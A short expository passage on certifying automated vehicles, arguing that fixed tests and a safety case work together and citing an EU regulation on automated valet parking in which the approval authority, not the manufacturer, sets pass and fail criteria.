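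Fixed tests and a safety case work best together, with the tests as a minimum and the safety case covering everything they leave out. The EU's rules already combine them, though manufacturers may depart from the fixed parameters if they justify their own. For automated valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria, which protects against a manufacturer adjusting them to fit its results. A safety case needs the same protection, from a reviewer who can find its weakest claim and has the power to refuse approval.
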